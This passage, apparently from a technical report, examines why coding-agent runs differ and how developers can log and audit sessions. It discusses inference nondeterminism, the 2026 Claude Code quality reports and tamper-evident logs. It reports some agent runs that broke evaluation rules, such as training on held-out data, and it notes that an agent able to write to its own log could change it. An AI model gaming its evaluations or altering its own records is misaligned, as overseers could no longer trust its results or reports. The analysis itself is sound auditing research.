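In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded result. In the second, the two 4s together are just large enough to change it. The exact answer is 1008. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example of eight numbers whose sum has 102 possible results, depending on the order in which they are added.

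Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the order varies mainly because the server is busier at some times than at others. Many people assume the cause is that a chip's cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but repeating the same multiplication a thousand times on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. Each core can work through a whole sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and combine their partial results. In the example above, one core might hold the 1000 while another adds the two fours. Other customers' requests can therefore change the rounding in the developer's request, although none of their text reaches it.

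Most of these changes are too small to affect which token the model picks. But if the two highest-scoring tokens have almost the same score, a small change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City".

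The company then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This time all 1,000 answers were the same.

The effect can also change whether an answer is right. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent. A software bug can make the effect much worse. Another bug that Anthropic found in 2025 sometimes discarded the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

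### Deterministic serving in late 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to remove this variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes by processing the same text in different ways, such as alone or in a batch, and checking whether the models' token scores matched exactly.

With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic setups that Qin and colleagues tried produced matching scores in every comparison. In the fourth, the scores calculated while the model was writing a reply matched the scores for the same text supplied all at once in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, all four setups had mismatches in every type of test. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these setups may still be good enough for many purposes, but they don't guarantee an exact repeat. An engine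 that Qin and colleagues built matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models.

The main objection to deterministic serving has been that it is slow. In the first demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. Xin and colleagues found that the current deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that the order of addition stays the same. If results like these hold up in ordinary use, slowness will no longer be a strong reason to avoid determinism.

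All of this helps people who host a model themselves, but customers of a closed model depend on the provider to offer it. At temperatures above zero, they would also need the provider to fix the seed, the starting value for the server's random number generator.

### How small differences build up

An agent session gives chance many opportunities. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent probability of going differently from the original, for any reason. The probability that at least one of n steps does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5 per cent for the five steps of the date repair. In the example with the supplier's invoices, the agent edited the date code at step 46:

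1 − 0.99⁴⁶ ≈ 0.37

So a repeat would have a 37 per cent chance of having departed from the original by that edit. If the probability per step were 5 per cent, the chance would be 91 per cent.

Some departures are harmless. An agent that opens two files in the opposite order may well write the same code afterwards. But if it opens a different file and finds a different convention there, that file becomes part of its context for every later step.

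### How much coding agents vary

Most 2026 studies of run-to-run variation compare test results or scores, not the text of the code. Two different fixes can both pass the same tests, so the figures understate how often an agent writes different code.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, ran the same agent with and without feedback from a simulated user. The feedback started only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts were made under the same conditions and should have had the same results. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent) passed in one run and failed in the other. With a second model, 104 of 820 tasks did.

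*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) also found that temperature zero didn't make results repeatable. The study ran each agent configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 sessions in total, and in one case the success rate varied more at temperature zero than at 0.6. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that success rates for the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

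On harder tasks, one successful log can be very weak evidence that the agent would succeed again. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 operations research problems, such as planning and scheduling, three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time.

Some agents vary less between runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which also tests web development, Claude Fable 5's overall score varied about a sixth as much between runs as those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, though three runs per model give only a rough estimate. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4.1 produced code that passed the functional checks on 4.8 per cent of tasks in each of five runs. But a rate that low has little room to vary, and a constant average doesn't show that the agent wrote the same code each time.

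Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task in much greater depth, asking agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times and scored each result by its AUC on flights the agents had never seen. The original program scored 0.7148, and the averages for the six combinations ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a gap of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was larger, at 0.0107. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the agent that was worse on average scored higher 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

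The runs also differed in whether the agent followed the rules. In ten of the 312, it broke the rules on data, for example by training on the file it was supposed to use only for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were among these ten. The prompt was the same every time, so someone who read only one log might have concluded that the agent was honest or that it cheated, depending on the log. These figures include the effects of any changes the hosts made during the experiment, but anyone who uses a hosted model is exposed to such changes too.

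### Running the step again without the instruction

The reviewer of the date repair wants to know whether the line "Prefer established libraries to hand-written parsing" led to the library. Deleting the line and running the step once would prove very little. If the model made the two-letter change, it might have done so with the line in place. A useful replay repeats both versions many times:

1. Restore the project's files and the request x₃ as they were just before the edit.
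2. Make a second request, x₃′, that differs only in lacking the line.
3. Send each request fifty times.
4. Count how often the model chooses the library.

Imagine that it chooses the library in 40 of the 50 runs with the line and 30 of the 50 without it. The difference is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. The standard error shows how much this difference would typically vary if the developer repeated the whole experiment:

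SE = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.089

The 95 per cent interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.089, or roughly 2.5 to 37.5 points. The line probably makes the library more likely, but the data are almost as consistent with an effect that hardly matters as with one well worth fixing. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take about 154 runs of each version, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 615. That many runs would be affordable for one step, but could be very expensive for whole sessions.

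The formula is unreliable when the results are close to 0 or 100 per cent. If the model chose the library in all 20 runs with each request, the standard error would be zero, as if 20 runs had ruled out any effect. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) notes that a better method, the Newcombe interval, gives 16 points on either side of zero in that case. For the 40 and 30 runs above, it gives an interval of about 2 to 36 points, so the simple formula is accurate enough there.

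A replay could use the design of Hagar's experiment, which tested whether a remembered sentence about the user, such as a favourite news publisher, changed which sources an agent cited on the 2026 US elections. The tool can run the two conditions in random order. If the developer instead ran all fifty copies of x₃ on Monday and all fifty of x₃′ on Tuesday, a silent update in between could be mistaken for an effect of the line. Hagar also included an irrelevant sentence about a houseplant, which had no detectable effect on the citations. For the date repair, the developer could replace the line with one about naming files, to check whether the instruction's content matters or any extra line would have the same effect.

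The result also depends on where the replay starts. Hagar reran each session from the beginning, whereas a replay from step 3 keeps the search at step 2 unchanged. If the line had prompted the agent to search for date libraries, deleting it at step 3 would miss that part of its effect, because the search would already be in the request. Starting from step 1 would capture the full effect, but the sessions would differ in more ways and the developer would need more runs.

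In a longer session, the model's earlier reasoning might also mention the line. Deleting the line from the instruction file would leave that reasoning in place, and the developer can't edit the reasoning because it is an encrypted string.

### The average effect and the original run

Replaying the run many times from the same point gives an estimate of what the line does on average. The original run was a single sample that depended on random numbers and on the other customers' requests in its batch, and the developer has no record of either.

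Suppose the true percentages are exactly 80 and 60. By the reasoning used earlier for 70 and 65 per cent, the line made the difference in somewhere from 20 to 40 of every 80 runs that chose the library. The probability that it made the difference in the original session is therefore between 25 and 50 per cent, and repeating the replay more times cannot narrow that range.

With deterministic serving and a recorded seed, the developer could reproduce the original run exactly, then delete the line, keep the seed and see what the model did. This would give a definite answer, but one that depends partly on how the server turns random numbers into tokens. Another server could use the same probabilities with an equally valid sampling method, and deleting the line might change the output on one server but not the other.

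## What could users learn from their logs when Claude Code got worse in 2026?

Customers often can't replay an old session on the model and settings it used, so someone who suspects a coding agent has got worse may have to compare old logs with new ones. Many Claude Code users were in this position in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. On April 23, Anthropic published its account of what had gone wrong, so readers can compare what users had inferred from their logs with what the company found.

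The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates her report, issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page, to April 2. She wrote that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. The data came from *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* by the developer benvanik (2026), whom *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an outside account, identifies as Ben Vanik. Claude wrote the analysis from his 6,852 session files, which covered four projects from January 30 to April 1 and contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls.

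### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

The encrypted signature on each block of reasoning, which AWS's *Thinking encryption* also describes, hides the words but gets longer as the reasoning does. In 7,146 of Vanik's blocks, the file held both a signature and readable text, and their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. He used this relationship to estimate the length of the reasoning in the other 10,725 blocks, which had no readable text. His figures imply a simple rule:

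estimated characters of text = characters of signature / 2.65

By this rule, McCanna's 600-character signature would stand for about 226 characters.

| Period | Blocks with readable text | Estimated median length | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 8 | 100% | 2,200 characters | |
| Late February | 100% | 720 | −67% |
| March 1 to 5 | Nearly 100% | 560 | −75% |
| From March 12 | 0% | 600 | −73% |

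Vanik concluded that reasoning had fallen by about two-thirds before Anthropic began to hide it, and that hiding it kept users from noticing. The February fall doesn't depend on the estimate, because the text was still readable then. The estimate is needed only from March 5, and it shows almost no change from the days just before the text disappeared. His figures are therefore no evidence that Anthropic cut reasoning further once users could no longer see it.

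The readable text was probably a summary of the reasoning. Encrypting a text and storing it as ordinary characters typically makes it about a third longer, plus some fixed overhead. A ratio of 2.65 would fit a summary about half as long as the original. If so, the signature is a better measure of the reasoning's length than the text Vanik compared it with.

### What would break the estimate

The method assumes that signatures kept the same format. If Anthropic had started to compress them or add other data when it hid the text, the March estimates would be wrong. Some blocks from March 5 to 11 had readable text and others didn't, so comparing their signatures might have revealed a change in format, but the analysis doesn't report such a comparison.

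A more serious problem is that the length of a typical block doesn't measure how much the model reasoned in total. Suppose the model used to write one block of 2,200 characters before a series of tool calls, and now writes three blocks of 733 characters between them. The median would fall by 67 per cent although the model reasoned just as much. Something like this could have happened when Claude Code switched on February 9 to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason at each turn. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, turning this mode off on Claude Opus 4.6 also stops the model from reasoning between tool calls. Vanik could have tested this explanation by adding up the signature lengths for each task.

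The median length of the reasoning blocks can also leave out the worst failures. If the model doesn't reason at all in a turn, that turn presumably leaves no block, so it can't lower the median.

The baseline is weak too. Anthropic made adaptive thinking the default as part of the Opus 4.6 launch, so the data up to February 8 probably comes mostly from an older model. There is also much less of this early data. Vanik's percentages imply about 1,160 edits between January 30 and February 12, compared with about 14,400 in the following 23 days.

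### Changes in how the agent worked

The tool calls are easier to interpret because nobody has to estimate them. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit up to February 12, and 2.0 from March 8 to 23. The share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent. These large changes are good evidence that the agent worked differently in these sessions.

The logs are much weaker evidence of the cause. In the week of January 26, the agent read 21.8 files per edit, and a week later it read 6.3. That fall is as steep as the one Vanik attributes to reduced reasoning, but it happened before any change Anthropic has dated. The earlier fall may reflect different tasks or a small number of edits.

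Vanik also changed how he worked, going from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. Subagents made 26 per cent of the March requests. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, the main agent's log contains an edit without a read. In *Issue*, the Hacker News discussion of Laurenzo's report, a user called woah suggested another cause, that dozens of agents might have produced code that was now hard for any agent to work on.

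Some of the most quoted figures are unreliable. Vanik wrote a script that catches phrases such as "should I continue?" and forces the agent to keep working. It caught 173 of these phrases after March 8 and none before. But he wrote the script in response to these incidents, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script wasn't running yet. Searching the older messages for the same phrases would have been a fairer comparison.

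The table lists 1,498 requests to the model for February but 5,608 user prompts. Each prompt normally requires at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing. This makes the apparent 80-fold rise in requests, to 119,341 in March, unreliable. Vanik's estimate that the cost of his usage rose from $345 to $42,121 is unreliable for the same reason.

He also suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. After March 8, the median signature was 8.8 times as long in the best hour of the day as in the worst, compared with 2.6 times before. But the best hour contained only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio after March 8 is also 2.6.

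### Anthropic's first reply

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, answered on GitHub on April 6 and repeated his reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" that didn't affect the reasoning or the limits on it. Claude Code had stopped asking for summaries because most people didn't look at them and leaving them out made replies faster.

Cherny thought the missing text had probably influenced the analysis. That objection applies only to March, since the text was readable during the February fall. He offered two explanations for February, adaptive thinking and a lower default for effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons. But he dated the lower default to March 3, so of the two, only adaptive thinking could have affected late February.

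Cherny closed the issue and called it "a fairly clear default effort issue". Vanik, who posts on Hacker News as noxa, had already written that he was using maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. He didn't say when he had chosen those settings, but if he had used them throughout, neither of Cherny's explanations would fit his sessions.

Another user, JamesSwift, sent Anthropic the identifiers of five conversations. Cherny read the conversations and confirmed that every request had asked for high effort, so the default setting was not the cause. The model had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts, such as part of a git commit's identifier, and its answers were correct in the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off. Users who tried this disagreed about the result.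 One, virtualritz, wrote that Claude was as good as before March, while JamesSwift soon reported more poor answers.

### The three changes in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected | Effect Anthropic reported |
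|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness and repetition; no figure |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus models |

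Anthropic had lowered the default because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Claude Code announced the change in a dialog, but one user, richardjennings, wrote on Hacker News that he found out only after the quality of his results had collapsed.

The bug came from a change meant to save money. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Instead, it instructed the API at every later turn to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using tools, the model lost even the reasoning from its current task. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) routinely worked in them. He had 11 open when he read Anthropic's report, and he estimated that he wrote more prompts in old sessions than in new ones.

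The instruction to write less limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and the final response to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for weeks and found no loss of quality. The company found the 3 per cent drop only later, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The report gives no margin of error for the drop.

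Several things delayed the diagnosis. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's staff often used test versions of Claude Code instead of the public one, and an experiment on its internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was the change that hid the reasoning in March. If it was, hiding the reasoning did more than change the display, although in this case it would have protected users from the bug.

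Public benchmarks could miss the bug because it occurred only after an hour of inactivity. A commenter on Hacker News pointed to an outside tracker that showed no decline in Claude Code. If that tracker started every task in a new session, it would never have triggered the bug.

### Which conclusions held up?

| What users concluded from their logs | What the logs support | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
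| Reasoning text disappeared between March 5 and 12 | Correct, almost to the day | Confirmed that Claude Code had begun hiding it |
| Reasoning fell by two-thirds in February | Blocks got shorter; the total is unknown | Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking; the April report doesn't mention it |
| Anthropic hid the text to conceal a cut | Nothing about the motive | The aim was faster replies |
| The agent edited more files without reading them | Correct for Vanik's sessions; cause unknown | No separate explanation |
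| Reasoning depended on how busy the servers were | Very little | The servers that run the models were unaffected |
| Claude Code stored processed input for a shorter time from March 6 | Correct | Employees confirmed a deliberate change |

The last row comes from a separate analysis by Sean Swanson, which *Thinking Depth Regression* describes. Providers keep a temporary copy of input they have already processed, called a prompt cache, so that the next request costs less. In the 119,866 requests Swanson examined, every copy made until March 5 lasted an hour, while most made from March 8 lasted only five minutes. He could date the change this precisely because the logs recorded how long each copy lasted.

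After Anthropic's report, *Thinking Depth Regression* withdrew its claim that the change in durations was deliberate and attributed it to the deletion bug instead. The withdrawal seems mistaken, because the bug began on March 26, almost three weeks after the durations changed, and *Thinking Depth Regression* had already quoted an Anthropic employee, Jarred Sumner, calling the change optimisation work. The bug also caused cache misses, so both it and the change in durations could have made users reach their limits sooner.

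Vanik's estimates of reasoning length showed no sign of the three changes in Anthropic's report. The median barely moved when the default effort fell on March 4, as one would expect if he was already using maximum effort. His data ended six days after the deletion bug began and two weeks before the instruction to write less. Near the end, he interrupted the agent 11.4 times per thousand tool calls, up from 5.9 earlier in March. The bug may have contributed, but he had also come to distrust the agent and may have interrupted it more for that reason.

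Users had little chance of finding the bug from a session file, which presumably still held the older reasoning in encrypted form even though Claude Code's requests instructed the API to ignore it. The requests would have been much more useful because, unlike the routing errors of 2025, all three changes were in the harness and altered what Claude Code sent. The effort level was a parameter, the deletion was an explicit instruction to the API, and the limits on length were in the system prompt. A developer who had captured requests from before and after could have found all three, although the deletion would have appeared only in a session that had been idle. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), Claude Code gained an option to log complete requests and responses on April 16, when two of the three problems were already over.

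Even then, a developer would have known only that the requests had changed, not that the results were worse. Suppose the instruction to write less reduced the success rate from 80 to 77 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop, a developer would need to run about 2,900 tasks with the instruction, which was in use for four days, and another 2,900 without it.

Users could learn other facts only from Anthropic. A captured request would show the repeated deletions, but not that Anthropic had meant to delete the reasoning only once. Users also couldn't see how many other people had the same problem, and the report doesn't give that number. Anthropic also had the source code. When it later gave Opus 4.7 the relevant code to review, the model found the bug, although Opus 4.6 did not.

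### What happened in February?

The earliest change in Anthropic's report dates from March 4. By then, according to Vanik, the typical block of reasoning had already shrunk by two-thirds and the agent was reading far fewer files before each edit. The report covers complaints from "the past month". It does not mention adaptive thinking, although Cherny had named it as a possible cause of the February decline and said Anthropic was investigating it.

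Adaptive thinking is the most plausible explanation for the shorter blocks, because it changed how the model divided up its reasoning around the time the blocks got shorter. It could have made the model reason less overall or spread the same amount of reasoning over more blocks. Only the first would support Vanik's claim. The hidden limit on subscribers that Vanik suspected would also explain the shorter blocks, but the logs contain no specific evidence of it. Anthropic says it never intentionally makes its models worse. If true, that would rule out a deliberate reduction in quality, but not a change that the company expected to be harmless.

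The gap also appears in March. JamesSwift checked his old messages to colleagues and dated the decline he had noticed to around March 20 to 23. He said he had always used high effort, the deletion bug didn't begin until March 26, and the instruction to write less came later still, so none of the three changes can explain when his trouble started. The cause may have been chance or the much larger context window that other users blamed, but his conversations also included the turns in which Cherny found no reasoning at all. The April report doesn't give the findings of the investigation into those turns.

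Vanik had asked Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens with every response. Anthropic's API now does this, so users can compare the total amount of reasoning before and after a future change. For February, they have only the signatures in any session files they kept.

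## What would a more complete record contain?

A developer who starts a session today can keep far more than Vanik had in his session files. Most of the extra material exists during the session anyway, so saving it mainly takes preparation. For the date repair, the record might consist of this:

```
harness          agent-cli 1.8.0
project          commit 7c1e0a4, plus uncommitted changes
container        sha256:93fe07...
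model requested  model-a
model reported   model-a-2026-08-20
settings         effort: high
requests         5 files, with the responses
tool output      4 files, uncut
human edits      snapshots of the code until the commit
```

Someone who has the exact release number can install the same harness later and capture its instruction stack again. The commit identifies every file that git tracks, but not the developer's uncommitted changes or the files that `.gitignore` excludes, so the developer has to save those separately. If the session ran in a container, a reviewer could open the container's image, which is a packaged copy of an operating system and its installed software, and see whether `dateutil` was installed.

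The captured requests would show whether the harness had told the model about the open `requirements.txt`. They would also contain any shortened tool results the model received, while the output files would hold the rest of the output. If the developer later replaced the library by hand, the snapshots would show the change, but the developer would have to give the reason in the commit message.

Some evidence is missing from the log because nobody produced it. Khan and Kumar K S estimated that 23.4 per cent of the episodes in which Copilot edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95 per cent interval 17.1 to 35.7). They counted almost anything as a check, from running a test to opening the changed page in a browser. Someone who has the code and the container image can still run a skipped test afterwards.

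| Gap | Record that narrows it | Who can make it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the harness adds | Exact release, captured requests | The developer | Text the provider's server adds |
| Context the harness removes | Every request, including those after compaction | The developer | What an encrypted summary still contains |
| Tasks passed to subagents | A readable copy of each task | The harness's maker, or a developer who modifies the harness | Whether the copy matches the encrypted message |
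| Side effects of commands | Container image, uncut tool output, process records | The developer | Changes in outside services, and which effects mattered |
| Reasoning | The full trace | The provider, or anyone who runs an open-weight model | Whether the stated reasons were the causes |
| Hidden states | The states, or the weights and exact text needed to recompute them | Anyone who runs an open-weight model | Whether the model used what a probe finds |
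| Memory of training data | Training data that others can search | The model's developer | Whether the model recalled the fix this time |
| Identity of the model | Requested and reported names, settings, time | The developer, as far as the provider reports them | Silent updates and misrouted requests |
| Chance | The seed, on a server with deterministic calculations | Whoever runs the model | Whether an equally valid way of sampling would have given other code |
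| Human work | Snapshots, abandoned sessions, notes of reasons | The developer | What people read, knew and noticed |

### Three designs for keeping such a record

Hagar's auditing framework, TRACE, saves the most complete record of what a harness does. It runs experiments in Pi, a small open-source harness that can read, write and edit files and run shell commands. TRACE always uses the same release of Pi and starts each run in a fresh temporary folder. It also stops Pi from loading instruction files or skills from the researcher's computer.

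Before each call to the model, TRACE saves the context Pi has assembled and the request Pi is about to send. It also saves the tool definitions, the tool calls and any changes to files in the folder. If the agent has memories, the record shows which ones Pi selected, how it worded them and how they reached the model. A researcher can also replace a search tool with one that always returns the same results, so that changes to a web page don't affect a comparison.

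If the date repair had run in TRACE, the reviewer would have had almost everything on the developer's side of the connection. But TRACE doesn't reproduce Claude Code or Codex, and Hagar warns that its findings may not hold for such products. TRACE is a very good way to set up a new experiment, but it doesn't help with a session that has already run in another harness.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Messy Middle*, start from the agents that developers already use. Their schema gives each request a record with five layers:

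- execution: the time, the token counts and whether the request succeeded
- routing: the model requested, the model that answered and any fallbacks
- task: what the developer was trying to do, and in which project
- identity: the session, the agent and a pseudonym for the developer
- outcome: the commit or pull request that resulted, if any

A prototype called Agent Token Manager fills in these records from two sources. One is the agent's session file. The other is a gateway, a relay program that the requests pass through on their way to the provider. Over 93 days, the prototype covered 51 sessions with 6,775 requests, but its gateway recorded only 91 of them. The other 98.7 per cent came from agents that had logged in with a subscription instead of an API key, and this gateway could not see those. (The figure describes the habits of one small group.)

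The gateway's record matters most when it disagrees with the session file. In a trial of 60 requests, the session file listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 every time, but the gateway had sent every request to MiniMax-M2.7. Someone with only the session file would have credited all 60 answers to the wrong company's model.

The two sources share no request number, so the prototype pairs their entries by time, token count and model name. Hou and colleagues have not measured how often this goes wrong. Matching on model name looks risky, because the names differ exactly when one model was substituted for another. Matching on the name the harness requested would avoid this problem, if the gateway saves that name.

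Neither source shows whether anyone accepted the code. To find out, a program would have to link each session to a later commit. Until that commit appears, the program can't tell a session still in progress from an abandoned one. The schema also has no field for prompt text. For the date repair, it could show which model made the edit and its cost, but not whether the model's input included the line about established libraries.

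OpenTelemetry is an open standard for software telemetry. It describes each operation as a span with a start, an end and named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the attribute names for model calls, including those for the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the seed and the token counts. Shared names would make agents much easier to compare, since the vendors covered by *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) each publish their own format.

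OpenTelemetry's conventions advise against saving instructions, prompts and outputs by default, because they are often sensitive and large. The same advice applies to tool definitions, which made up more than three-quarters of the Claude Code request that Paixão and colleagues examined. A harness can therefore follow the conventions whether it saves all of the request's text or none of it.

The conventions are also unfinished. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reports that their status in November was still "Development", although they had grown to cover agents and whole workflows. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that spans don't capture where a piece of reasoning came from or how old a memory is. If the agent reads an outdated memory at step 3 and this causes a failure at step 18, nothing in the spans would connect the two. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds that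 such standards don't fully capture the agent's reasons for its tool calls. A harness could save a memory's age in a custom attribute, but it could not do the same for reasoning that it receives only in encrypted form.

### What researchers should report

Published studies often leave out much simpler things. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI's models and came with published materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

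The guidelines, which 22 researchers wrote and last revised in June 2026, distinguish what a study must report from what it should report. Authors must give the exact version of the model or tool, the settings they chose and the date of the study. They must also publish their non-confidential prompts, describe any instruction files, skills and subagents, and summarise which tools the agent had.

Researchers should also report default settings, full tool definitions and a log of each session. The log should include tool calls and their results, the agent's plans, and when a person approved or rejected something. If a commercial tool hides part of the process, researchers must say so.

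A study could meet all the general requirements without publishing any tool results, because the session log is only a recommendation. That is understandable, since a log may contain private code. But studies that observe how people use a commercial tool must publish the prompts and responses, unless that would identify participants or reveal confidential material.

When a vendor doesn't publish its instructions, Baltes and colleagues ask authors to record at least the tool's version and the date. Other researchers can then capture most of the missing text, as long as the vendor still distributes that version.

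Researchers have no similar way to recover an old server configuration. OpenAI's API can return a fingerprint of the configuration that produced a reply, and the guidelines recommend reporting it. If two replies have different fingerprints, the configuration changed between them, but a researcher can't ask OpenAI to run the earlier one again.

### Proving that nobody changed the log

In a dispute, a detailed log isn't worth much if the person who kept it could have edited it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

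hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function, and the plus sign joins the two texts. If someone alters entry 3, its stored hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 4. Khan and Kumar K S built a chain of 42,398 entries from their 45 sessions, then changed the recorded outcome of one action in the middle. Their program detected the change, and checking the whole chain took about a third of a second.

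This test covers the easiest case. If the developer in the date repair deletes entry 3 and recomputes every hash after it, the shorter chain is still consistent. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan, describes the usual remedy. A witness outside the developer's control regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness had stored these for the original chain, the shorter one would match neither.

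A witness can only compare the log with what the recorder reported earlier, so the article goes too far in presenting it as the answer to missing entries in general.

| What happened | Chain alone | Chain with outside witness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered an entry and nothing else | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deleted an entry after the witness had stored its numbers, then recomputed the chain | Not detected | Detected |
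| Someone did the same before the witness had stored any numbers that covered the entry | Not detected | Not detected |
| The recorder never wrote the entry | Not detected | Not detected |

Unrecorded inputs belong in the last row. Holmwood found 26 programs missing from Claude Code's telemetry. A hash chain can reveal changes to recorded entries, but it would not have revealed that those programs were never recorded. An agent that can write to its own log can also change it, which is another reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

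### Secrets, storage and the people in the log

The more a log contains, the more harm it can do if it leaks. In the 45 sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 1,326 records from 16 sessions contained text that looked like a password or an access token. Only 208 of these records were clear matches, and they contained five different tokens between them, but an intruder might need only one. Most of the 1,326 records were messages from the agent (654) or inputs to its tools (628), because agents repeat secrets they have come across.

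Their own log leaves out prompts, messages, commands and file contents before anything is written to disk, so it contains none of this text and takes up a fifth of the space of the original files. For the date repair, it would show that the agent edited a file and then ran a check, but it would not include the code or the instruction. It would be safe to share, but the reviewer could not use it to answer their question. A filter that removed only secrets would keep more of the explanation, but a program can recognise the format of an access token much more easily than it can tell private code from public code.

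Some designs instead store less than the full text. The one in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can save a hash of the model's input along with a short preview. If a reviewer later rebuilds the request from the project and the harness release, a matching hash confirms that the copy is exact. But a single wrong character, perhaps in a timestamp, makes the hashes differ, and comparing them doesn't show where the mistake is.

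For software in production, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the full text in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference to it in the telemetry. This seems the best compromise for most companies, because reviewers with permission can read everything, but other people who look at the telemetry can't see the text.

Storage is a smaller problem than it first appears. The 45 original session files cover five months of work and total only 76 megabytes. Captured requests are much bigger. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues published, a typical request had about 120,000 tokens, or roughly half a megabyte of text, and the average session had 84 requests, which would take around 40 megabytes. But each request repeats most of the one before, so a program that saved every piece of text only once would need far less space.

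Developers' privacy is harder to protect. Hou and colleagues imagine a senior engineer who fixes a certain kind of bug in two or three requests and a junior one who needs nine. Hou and colleagues see a chance for coaching, but a manager could use the same numbers to rank staff. The researchers propose that companies collect data only from people who agree, let them withdraw, never report on very small groups, delete raw session files after a set time and ban individual rankings. A company could break most of these rules without changing the software. Snapshots of human edits would make the problem worse, because they record the developer's work as closely as the agent's.

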